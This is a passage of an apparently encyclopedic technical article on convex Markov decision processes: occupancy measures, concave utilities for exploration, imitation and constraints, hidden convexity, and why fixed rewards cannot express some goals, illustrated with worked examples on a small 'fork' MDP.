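# Convex Markov decision processes: reinforcement learning with non-linear objectives over occupancy measures, and their use in fairness and human feedback

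## What is an occupancy measure, and how does ordinary reinforcement learning use it?

A convex Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential choice in which the goal is a function of how often a decision-maker visits each situation and what it does there. It generalizes the model behind reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, showed that the more general model also covers imitating an expert, exploring without any reward, and control under constraints. Other researchers have since applied it to fairness and to learning from human feedback. All of this work uses the occupancy measure, which is already present in ordinary RL, though textbooks often give it little attention.

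### States, actions and return

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A starting distribution $\mu$ gives the chance that a run begins in each state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. The state and action sets are finite in what follows.

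A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if these probabilities do not change over time, and deterministic if it never randomises. An agent could also base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but in ordinary RL this gains nothing because some stationary policy is always optimal. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) includes this result.

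To compare policies one needs a single score for a run that may never end. The usual choice is the discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum to the size of a single reward. Many texts omit it, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The alternative is the long-run average reward per step, which gives every moment equal weight and so ignores anything that happens only at the beginning.

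The running example is a small MDP called the fork. It has three states: start, left and right. From the start, the agent goes left with probability $p$ or right with probability $1-p$, then stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent makes only one decision, so $p$ describes the whole policy.

### The occupancy measure

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

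The occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is the expected share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so $d$ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the weights as a probability distribution over time steps. Suppose that after every step the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$. Then $d(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent's last move is action $a$ in state $s$. With a discount factor of 0.9, such a run lasts ten steps on average.

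In the fork, the agent is at the start only at time 0, which carries a weight of 0.1. The remaining 0.9 goes to whichever side it chose. Adding up over actions, the state occupancies are

$$d(\text{start})=0.1,\qquad d(\text{left})=0.9p,\qquad d(\text{right})=0.9(1-p).$$

The start's 0.1 divides into $0.1p$ for the pair (start, go left) and $0.1(1-p)$ for (start, go right). These numbers depend on starting the sum at time 0. Zahavy and colleagues, and Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, write the sum from time 1, which would drop the start and leave a total of 0.9. Both papers then use constraints that fit a sum from time 0, so this looks like only a slip of notation.

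The average occupancy measure replaces the discounted weights by equal ones:

$$d(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

In the fork example, the start state now has occupancy 0, the left state $p$ and the right state $1-p$. The limit exists for every stationary policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) points out that it may not exist for policies that change over time. For example, an agent that alternates between two behaviours for longer and longer stretches never settles on a long-run share of time in each state.

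### Which occupancies are possible?

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy of some policy. An agent cannot spend half its time in a room that it can hardly ever reach. In the discounted case the possible occupancies are exactly the solutions of

$$d(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

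The inequality rules out negative time. The equation is a conservation law that holds for each state $s$. Its left side is the total time the agent spends in $s$, whatever it does there. Its right side covers the two ways the agent can be in $s$. Either the run began there, or the agent took some action $a'$ in some state $s'$ and moved to $s$. The second term is multiplied by $\gamma$ because the agent arrives in $s$ one step after it was in $s'$. Milosevic and Scherf derive the equation this way, by separating out the first time step and shifting the time index for the rest. Adding the equations over all states shows that $d$ sums to one, so that needs no separate constraint.

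For the left branch of the fork, the equation requires $d(\text{left})$ to equal $0.9$ times the sum of $0.1p$ (arrivals from the start) and $0.9p$ (staying on the left). This gives $0.9p$, which is the correct value.

In the average-reward version, the constraints have no initial-state term and no discount factor. The time spent in a state must equal the flow into it, $\sum_a d(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$, and a separate constraint is now needed to make $d$ sum to one.

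All these conditions are linear in $d$, so if two occupancies satisfy them, every weighted average of the two does too. The set of possible occupancies is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. More specifically, it is a polytope, the higher-dimensional relative of a polygon, with flat sides and finitely many corners. For the fork, this occupancy polytope is a line segment. One end is the occupancy of the policy that always goes left ($p=1$), the other is that of the policy that always goes right ($p=0$), and the occupancies of all randomised policies lie in between.

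Given a point of the polytope, one can read off a policy that produces it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

This is the share of the time in $s$ that the agent spends on $a$. At the fork's start it gives $0.1p/0.1=p$. Applying the formula to the occupancy of a policy that depends on the whole history gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy. Hazan and colleagues use this classical result to justify considering only stationary policies. If a goal depends on behaviour only through $d$, some stationary policy therefore does as well as any history-dependent one, whether or not the goal is a sum of rewards.

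The formula is undefined in a state the agent never visits, because it divides 0 by 0. In the discounted case this is harmless, since any action will do in such a state, and Zahavy and colleagues pick one uniformly at random. Several policies can therefore share one occupancy measure. For problems of fixed length, *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) groups deterministic policies that differ only in unreachable states, because their state-action frequencies are identical.

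For the average case, Luo and Pappas assume that under every stationary policy there is only one group of states that the process can keep returning to. The fork violates this assumption because an agent on the left can never reach the right. Its average occupancy gives the start zero weight, so the formula cannot recover $p$, even though $p$ alone determines how time is divided between left and right. The fork is therefore a discounted example from here on.

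### Ordinary reinforcement learning as a linear programme

The expected return of a policy depends on the policy only through its occupancy. To see this, write the expectation at each time step as a sum over state-action pairs and exchange the order of the two sums:

$$J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The return is the inner product of reward and occupancy, which is the sum of each reward times the share of time spent collecting it. If the reward per step is 1 on the left of the fork, 0.5 on the right and 0 at the start, the return is $0.9p+0.45(1-p)=0.45+0.45p$.

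Ordinary RL is then a linear programme, meaning that it maximises a linear function of $d$ subject to linear equations and inequalities. At least one corner of the polytope is always optimal. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, and the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the fork with these rewards, the best corner is $p=1$. If both sides gave the same reward, every $p$ would be optimal, including the corners.

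The corners are exactly the occupancies of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof. If a deterministic policy's occupancy were an average of two others, both would have to be zero wherever it is zero, because occupancies are never negative. Their policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancies would be equal. The deterministic policy's occupancy is therefore a corner. Conversely, every corner is the unique best point for some reward, and every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, so every corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy.

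Luo and Pappas prove the same for average occupancies under their assumption, and add that neighbouring corners differ only in the action taken in one state. Their example is a sensor deciding when to spend energy on a transmission. The relevant corners are threshold rules, which transmit once a set number of steps have passed since the last delivery. Moving along the edge between two neighbouring rules means randomising whether to transmit at a single waiting time.

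### Concave functions and gradients

Goals that are not linear in $d$ can be concave or convex. A function $F$ is concave if its value at an average of any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. For example, the square roots of 0 and 4 are 0 and 2, which average 1, while the square root of the midpoint, 2, is about 1.41. A convex function satisfies the reverse inequality, and a linear function satisfies both. Some papers minimise a convex cost $f$ and others maximise a concave utility $F$, but the two problems are equivalent when $F=-f$.

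The gradient $\nabla F(d)$ is the list of slopes of $F$ at $d$, one for each state-action pair. Each entry is the rate at which $F$ rises when that pair gets slightly more weight. For the linear function $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ the gradient is the reward $r$ itself, at every $d$. For a curved function it changes from point to point. A concave function never rises above the flat approximation that its gradient defines,

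$$F(d')\ \le\ F(d)+\nabla F(d)\cdot(d'-d).$$

The square root function has slope 0.5 at 1, so its tangent line there reaches 2.5 at 4, above the true value of 2. The inequality makes it tractable to maximize a concave function over a convex set. If the gradient at $d$ shows no increase in any feasible direction, then no feasible point has a higher value, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not a global one.

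### Averaging policies is not averaging occupancies

The linear programme is well behaved, but it can rarely be written down for practical problems. Hazan and colleagues name chess and Go, whose state spaces are too large, and Atari games, whose transition probabilities the learner does not know. Many algorithms therefore adjust the policy directly, which is harder because the return is not a concave function of the policy.

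*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-decision example in which expected reward is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. The agent earns a reward only if it moves right in the first state and then up in the second, so its expected reward, as a fraction of that reward, is the product of the two moves' probabilities. A policy that makes each correct move with probability 3/4 earns 9/16, and one that makes each with probability 1/4 earns 1/16. The average of the two is 5/16. Averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that makes each correct move with probability 1/2 and earns only 4/16. If expected reward were concave, this policy would earn at least 5/16.

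The return is not convex in the policy either. A policy that always gets the first move right and the second wrong earns nothing, as does one that always gets the first wrong and the second right, but averaging their action probabilities again yields 4/16. The return is still linear in $d$. The nonlinearity comes from the mapping from policy to occupancy, because the time spent in a later state depends on the choices made in earlier ones, and probabilities along a path multiply.

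This is less of a problem for ordinary RL than it may seem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the algorithm sets each action probability separately, and the starting states used in training cover those an optimal policy would visit, then any policy the gradient cannot improve is optimal. Milosevic and Scherf are more cautious about neural networks, where the map from parameters to occupancy is highly non-convex and practical methods look for a local optimum.

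One kind of averaging does respect the geometry. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at the start of a run, say policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and follows it throughout. Its occupancy is the weighted average $\sum_i w_i d_i$, since a fraction $w_i$ of the runs produces $d_i$. In the two-decision example an even mixture earns 5/16, exactly the average. To find a stationary policy with the same occupancy, one reads it back from the averaged $d$:

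$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)},\qquad d_i(s)=\sum_a d_i(s,a).$$

The stationary equivalent weights each policy's behaviour in a state in proportion to how often that policy reaches the state. In the example, the better policy reaches the second state three times as often as the worse one, so the stationary equivalent moves up in that state with probability $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58$ rather than the plain average of $\tfrac12$. Both policies always visit the first state, so the probability of moving up there is the plain average, $\tfrac12$. The product of the two probabilities is again $\tfrac{5}{16}$.

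In the fork, the two kinds of averaging coincide because there is only one decision and every policy reaches it equally often. Tossing a coin between "always left" and "always right" before the run is the same as tossing it at the start state. A mixture and its stationary equivalent always have the same occupancy, but they generally behave differently within a single run. For example, in an MDP with one state and two actions, an even mixture of "always the first" and "always the second" repeats one action forever in each run, while the stationary policy with the same occupancy keeps switching between the two.

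## What is a convex Markov decision process?

Ordinary RL maximises a linear function of the occupancy measure. A convex Markov decision process keeps the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, and therefore the occupancy polytope $\mathcal K$, but replaces the linear function by a concave one:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ F(d).$$

Here $F$ is a concave function that maps an occupancy measure to a number. If $F(d)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, the problem is ordinary RL. A reward assigns a value to each state-action pair separately, whereas under $F$ the value of spending more time in a state can depend on how much time the agent already spends there or elsewhere. The polytope is closed and bounded, so if $F$ is continuous, some occupancy measure maximizes it, and some stationary policy produces that measure.

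*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) defines the same problem for runs of a fixed length $H$. Each step $h$ has its own occupancy measure $d_h$, and the objective is a sum $\sum_h f_h(d_h)$ in which every $f_h$ is concave.

### One problem, several names

Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex cost $f$, hence the names "convex MDP" and "convex RL". Lin and colleagues maximise a concave utility $F$ and call the problem concave utility RL (CURL). The names are synonyms because maximising $F=-f$ is the same as minimising $f$.

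The term "general utility" is less settled. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use it for any function of the occupancy, with convex MDPs as the special case of a convex cost and standard MDPs as the linear case. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, also allow an arbitrary function. But Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, assume concavity throughout, so their "general utilities" are what others call concave utilities. The word "concave" also varies in meaning. In Liu and colleagues' "concave utility" case, the cost they minimise is convex in the occupancy but concave in a second variable, which describes how the designer may have misspecified the utility.

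*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) builds on a proof that every CURL problem is also equivalent to a mean-field game, in which a very large number of identical agents each respond to the distribution of the whole population. Under this interpretation, $d$ describes how the population is distributed at least as naturally as it describes how one agent spends its time.

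### Which goals fit the definition?

A few rules are usually enough to check that a goal is concave. A sum or minimum of concave functions is concave, and so is a concave function of quantities that are linear in $d$. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, prove the last rule in its convex form and use it to include goals such as minimising the worst of several expected losses. Welfare functions, which combine the returns of several people into one score, fit the definition by the same rule if they are concave.

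Exploration is the standard example. An agent without any reward can try to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states, which means maximising the entropy

$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s),\qquad d(s)=\sum_a d(s,a).$$

The second derivative of $-x\log x$ is $-1/x$, which is negative, so each term is concave and so is the sum. In the fork, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is about 0.33 if the agent always goes left or always goes right, and about 0.95 if it tosses a fair coin. Santos and colleagues spread visits over state-action pairs instead, which also rewards variety in the actions. The slope of $-x\log x$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, so Lin and colleagues add a small constant to each occupancy inside the formula to keep the slope bounded.

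Even coverage of states means little when there are too many to visit. If a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state-action pair, Zhang and colleagues propose maximising the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top$. That eigenvalue equals

$$\min_{\lVert x\rVert=1}\ \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\big(x\cdot\phi(s,a)\big)^2,$$

which measures how well the agent covers the most neglected direction in feature space. For each fixed $x$ the sum is linear in $d$, so the minimum over $x$ is concave.

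In imitation learning, an expert's demonstrations replace the reward. The learner estimates the expert's occupancy measure $d_E$ from the demonstrations and maximises $F(d)=-\lVert d-d_E\rVert$ or the negative squared distance. Any norm is convex by the triangle inequality, so its negative is concave.

A designer may also specify a target distribution $q$ directly and minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from it, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The utility is

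$$F(d)=-\mathrm{KL}(d\,\Vert\,q)=-\sum_s d(s)\log\frac{d(s)}{q(s)}=H(d)+\sum_s d(s)\log q(s).$$

This is the entropy plus a linear function, so it is concave. If $q$ is uniform, the linear part is constant and the goal is pure exploration again. Setting $q$ to the expert's distribution gives another form of imitation. Zhang and colleagues include the imitation case, but their printed formula for $F$ lacks the minus sign that maximisation requires. The target need not be achievable. Suppose the fork's designer wants the agent to spend 0.4 of its time at the start, 0.4 on the left and 0.2 on the right. The agent always spends 0.1 of its time at the start, so the best it can do is divide the other 0.9 between left and right in the ratio two to one, with $p=2/3$.

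Hazan and colleagues also consider the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,d)$. It is infinite if the agent never visits a state that has positive probability under $q$, so minimizing it with a uniform $q$ can push the agent harder towards visiting every state than maximizing entropy does.

Convex MDPs can also include constraints on visits. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ subject to $\sum c(s,a)\,d(s,a)\le C$, where $c$ is a cost, such as time spent in a dangerous area. Each constraint makes a flat cut through the occupancy polytope, and the remaining set is still convex. Suppose the fork has rewards of 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and the agent may spend at most 0.6 of its time on the left. The best choice is $p=2/3$, which gives an objective value of 0.75. The optimal policy is randomised even though the objective is linear,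 because the cut creates a new corner in the middle of the segment. Zahavy and colleagues extend the framework to constraints of the form $g(d)\le 0$ with any convex $g$. Zhang and colleagues describe a softer alternative that subtracts a convex penalty for exceeding the limit from the return.

Energy management supplies a case in which the crowd reading is literal. Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, consider an electricity utility that switches household water heaters on and off so that their average consumption follows a target profile. A heater's state is its temperature and whether it is on, and $d_n$ is the distribution of heaters over states and actions at time step $n$. The loss is typically quadratic in the distribution. If $c(s,a)$ is the power a heater draws and $y_n$ the target, a natural version is

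$$F(d_1,\dots,d_N)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,d_n(s,a)-y_n\Big)^2.$$

A negative square is concave, and the quantity squared here is linear in $d_n$, so the result is concave in $d_n$. If the target is half of full power, switching every heater on and switching every heater off miss it by the same amount, while switching on half of them meets it exactly. The utility cannot reset the water to a chosen temperature every morning, so Marin Moreno and colleagues look for policies that return the heaters at the end of each day to the distribution they started with. This requirement is another linear constraint on the occupancies.

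### Goals that fall outside

Learning a diverse set of behaviours looks like a relative of exploration, but it has the wrong curvature. The algorithm DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") trains several policies, called skills, so that the states visited reveal which skill is running. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite its central objective as

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(d_z\,\Big\Vert\,\sum_k p(k)\,d_k\Big),$$

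where $p(z)$ is the probability of selecting skill $z$ and $d_z$ is its state occupancy. The expression measures how far the skills' occupancies lie from their common average. It is convex in the occupancies taken together, and DIAYN maximises it, so this is a general utility but not a convex MDP.

Suppose the fork has two equally likely skills, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Their score is $0.9\log 2\approx 0.62$, and swapping them gives the same score. Halfway between these two arrangements, each skill goes left or right with equal probability, so the skills are indistinguishable and the score is 0. The score is therefore not concave, since a concave function would be at least 0.62 at this midpoint.

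Minimising the same expression does give a convex MDP. Zahavy and colleagues show that with two equally likely "skills", the agent and a fixed expert, this becomes the objective of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains an agent until a classifier can no longer distinguish it from the expert.

Some goals that involve risk fall outside the definition for a different reason. An investor, for example, may care about bad runs as well as the average one. Suppose the two actions in the one-state MDP give rewards of 1 and 0 per step. The even mixture, which repeats one action forever, and the stationary policy, which keeps switching, have the same occupancy and so the same expected return, 0.5. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the standard deviation of the return is 0.5 for the mixture and about 0.11 for the stationary policy. Because both have the same $d$, no function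 of $d$, concave or not, can score the stationary policy higher.

Enlarging the state can fix this. If the state also records the reward collected so far, then in a run of fixed length the last state contains the total, and the occupancy includes the distribution of totals. This makes the state space much larger. Santos and colleagues use a similar construction for risk in the visits themselves. In their example, a robot should explore three rooms evenly, but trying to enter the third may damage it beyond repair. A policy that tries the third room explores well on some runs and badly on others, whereas one that alternates between the two safe rooms always gets the same intermediate result. To compare the policies, they use a risk measure that gives bad runs more weight, and recast the task as a larger "occupancy MDP" whose objective is still that risk measure.

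Not every objective with "risk" in its name needs this. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply the risk measure to the occupancy instead of to the return. Conditional value at risk, for instance, becomes the average reward over the worst fraction $\beta$ of discounted time:

$$\sup_t\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\Big[t-\tfrac1\beta\max\{0,\ t-r(s,a)\}\Big].$$

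This depends only on $d$, but it is a supremum of linear functions and therefore convex, so maximising it is again outside the class. In the fork, with rewards of 1 on the left, 0.5 on the right and 0 at the start, the average reward over the worst half of the time is 0.8 if the agent always goes left and 0.4 if it always goes right. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, the average is also 0.4, whereas concavity would require at least 0.6.

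The "risk-sensitive" criterion of Rosenberg and Mansour is a convex MDP objective. It raises the expected loss at each step, and the total expected loss, to a power greater than one, which makes the objective convex. But it penalises only large or uneven expected losses, so two policies with the same expected loss at each step get the same score, however much their individual runs differ.

### Hidden convexity

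A goal that passes all these tests is concave in the occupancy but may not be concave in the policy. Hazan and colleagues prove this for the entropy of visits, using an MDP with six states. In a numerical version, the agent moves from a start state to $x$ or $y$, and then to one of three final states. From $x$ it can reach the first or the middle one, and from $y$ the middle or the last. One policy goes to $x$ with probability 1/3 and then always to the first state. From $y$, it chooses the middle and last states with equal probability. A second policy is its mirror image. Both reach each final state with probability 1/3, which gives the highest possible entropy. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives final-state probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which have lower entropy.

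Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024) define this situation generally in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*. A function of $x$ is hidden convex if it equals $H(c(x))$, where $H$ is convex on a convex set and $c$ is an invertible change of variables satisfying $\lVert c(x)-c(y)\rVert\ge\mu\lVert x-y\rVert$ for some $\mu>0$. For maximisation, $H$ is concave. In a convex MDP, $x$ is the policy, $c$ maps it to its occupancy, and $H$ is the utility $F$.

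One of their toy examples, turned into a maximisation, shows why the inequality is needed. The function $x^2$ is not concave, but substituting $u=x^2$ turns it into the linear function $u$. On an interval from some $\delta>0$ to 1, the definition holds, and following the slope uphill leads to the maximum at 1. If the interval starts at 0, the inequality fails because squaring squeezes the points near 0 together, and a method that starts at 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. The corresponding problem in an MDP occurs at states the agent never reaches, where changing the policy does not change the occupancy.

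Hidden convexity rules out bad local optima only under certain conditions, and it does not guarantee fast convergence. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a hidden convex function with a single minimum on which every descent method, from a particular starting point, needs exponentially many steps in the dimension to reduce the value by three quarters. Zhang and colleagues prove that their gradient method converges to the global optimum when the policy lists each action probability separately. When the policy is defined by parameters such as a neural network's weights, Liu and colleagues guarantee only an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the parameters bring almost no first-order improvement.

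### How the class took shape

Most instances of convex MDPs are older than the general definition. Liu and colleagues trace the linear formulation of ordinary RL to work by Manne in 1960, and Zhang and colleagues trace constraints to Derman and Klein in 1965. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng formalised apprenticeship learning, a form of imitation, as minimising the distance between the agent's occupancy and the expert's. Hazan and colleagues later developed a method that covers any sufficiently smooth concave function of the state distribution, with entropy as their main example. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues extended policy gradient methods to concave functions of the full state-action occupancy.

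A year later, Zahavy and colleagues collected these lines of work in one table. Its rows include ordinary RL, apprenticeship learning, pure exploration, constrained MDPs and GAIL. Each row gives the objective and the two algorithms used together to solve it, one that sets a changing reward and one that trains the policy. The table also includes diverse skill discovery, but a footnote marks its objective as the exception.

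## Why can a fixed reward not express these goals?

A fixed reward is a reward function $r(s,a)$ that does not change with time, history or the policy being trained. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave utilities, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. These utilities therefore cannot be replaced with the kind of reward that most RL algorithms are designed for.

### The impossibility lemma

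Written for a utility $F$ instead of a cost, their lemma states that there are an MDP and a concave $F$ for which no fixed reward $r$ satisfies

$$\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\;=\;\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ F(d).$$

Several occupancy measures may tie for the maximum, so the proof compares sets of optimal occupancy measures. Every fixed reward has an optimal deterministic policy, because a linear function on the occupancy polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Some concave utilities, such as the entropy of visits, have no optimal deterministic policy in some MDPs. In those MDPs, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as the utility.

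In the fork, let $r_L$ and $r_R$ be the rewards per step on the left and right, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards for the first move in each direction. The return is

$$J(p)=0.1\,b_R+0.9\,r_R+p\,\big[0.1(b_L-b_R)+0.9(r_L-r_R)\big].$$

Only $p=1$ is optimal if the bracket is positive, and only $p=0$ if it is negative. For $p=1/2$ to be optimal, the reward must be equal on both sides, which makes the bracket zero and every $p$ optimal. An algorithm trained on that reward may therefore return "always left", one of the two policies with the lowest entropy. Adjusting the reward more finely doesn't help, because the optimum jumps between $p=0$ and $p=1$ when the bracket changes sign.

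The lemma is only an existence claim, and some curved utilities do have an equivalent fixed reward. For example, if the goal in the fork is to imitate an expert who always goes left, a reward of 1 for going left has the same single optimum.

If $d^*$ maximises a differentiable concave utility $F$, then using the gradient $\nabla F(d^*)$ as a fixed reward makes $d^*$ optimal, but other occupancies may tie with it. For example, the entropy gradient at $p=1/2$ gives left and right the same value, so the agent is indifferent among all policies. Constraints lead to the same difficulty. In the fork with rewards of 1 and 0.5, a penalty for each step on the left could replace the limit of 0.6 on time spent there. The agent always goes left if the penalty is below 0.5 and always goes right if it is above 0.5. At 0.5, the best permitted policy, $p=2/3$, ties with "always left", which breaks the limit.

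Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set for a fixed reward. Apart from states the agent never reaches, each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must consist of all policies that choose only from these lists, with any probabilities. So no fixed reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

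### What happens to the Bellman equation

Many RL algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best total reward obtainable from there on:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The Bellman equation breaks a long problem into one-step problems. This works only if the reward for a step does not depend on how the agent reached it or what the agent would have done elsewhere. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate one number for each state-action pair, then choose the action with the highest estimate in each state.

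Under a concave utility, these numbers may not exist independently of the policy. In the six-state example of Hazan and colleagues, $x$ leads to the first or the middle final state, and $y$ leads to the middle or the last. Suppose the agent reaches $x$ and $y$ equally often and must maximize the entropy of the final states. If it always moves from $y$ to the middle, then at $x$ it should always choose the first state. If it always moves from $y$ to the last, then at $x$ it should choose the first and the middle with equal probability. The best choice at $x$ therefore depends on behaviour at $y$, even though the agent can never get from $x$ to $y$, and the Bellman equation at $x$ has no term for this dependence.

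Some concave objectives do keep a modified Bellman equation. Entropy-regularised RL adds to the reward a bonus $\tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$, where $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s$ and $\tau>0$ sets the size of the bonus. The maximum in the Bellman equation then becomes a smooth version of itself,

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

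and the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. A KL penalty, which charges the agent for departing from a reference policy, works the same way, with each exponential multiplied by the reference policy's probability for that action. Both equations survive because the extra term depends only on how the agent chooses in its current state, and not on how often it visits other states.

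With no other reward, the entropy bonus makes $p=1/2$ the unique optimum in the fork, which no fixed reward can do. So a goal that no fixed reward can express can still have a Bellman equation. But random actions don't always cover the states evenly. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the bonus alone makes the agent pick either option with equal probability at every choice, so it ends in the middle state half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time, whereas even coverage would be a third each.

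### Tasks that deterministic policies can perform

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by any fixed reward, even when policies must be deterministic. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other deterministic policy does worse.

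Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. Write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes action $i$ in the first state and action $j$ in the second. Then $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ are acceptable, while $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ are not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, and that its score is the long-run average reward. Then $J(\pi_{ij})=\tfrac12[r(s_1,a_i)+r(s_2,a_j)]$, and so

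$$J(\pi_{12})+J(\pi_{21})=J(\pi_{11})+J(\pi_{22}).$$

Because the sums are equal, if both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well. Abel and colleagues report that changing the transitions or the discount factor does not remove the problem. They describe "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another task that a fixed reward cannot express.

A concave utility can separate $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ from $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. If $m$ is the share of time the agent spends taking the first action, the utility $-(m-\tfrac12)^2$ is 0 for the first pair and $-\tfrac14$ for the second. But a concave utility cannot exclude mixtures, so a policy that tosses a fair coin in each state also scores 0.

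Whether a fixed reward can express a task also depends on whether all acceptable policies must have the same return. Suppose every policy except $\pi_{22}$ is acceptable. No fixed reward gives the other three equal returns and $\pi_{22}$ a lower one. But if the acceptable policies may differ in return, a reward of 1 for the first action puts all three above $\pi_{22}$.

Abel and colleagues use linear programming to test whether a suitable reward exists. Once the policies' occupancies are known, each policy's return is linear in the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another is a linear constraint. The programme either finds a reward that meets these constraints or shows that there is none. They tested 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward, and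 the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, these results are only weak evidence of how often the goals people actually set would fail the test.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate ask more of a reward, namely that it rank all policies correctly and not just pick out the best. Their reason is practical: in a complex environment training rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones. Suppose $k$ rewards give returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$, and some rule turns these returns into a ranking of policies. They prove that a single fixed reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if it is the ranking by a weighted sum

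$$w_1J_1(\pi)+\dots+w_kJ_k(\pi).$$

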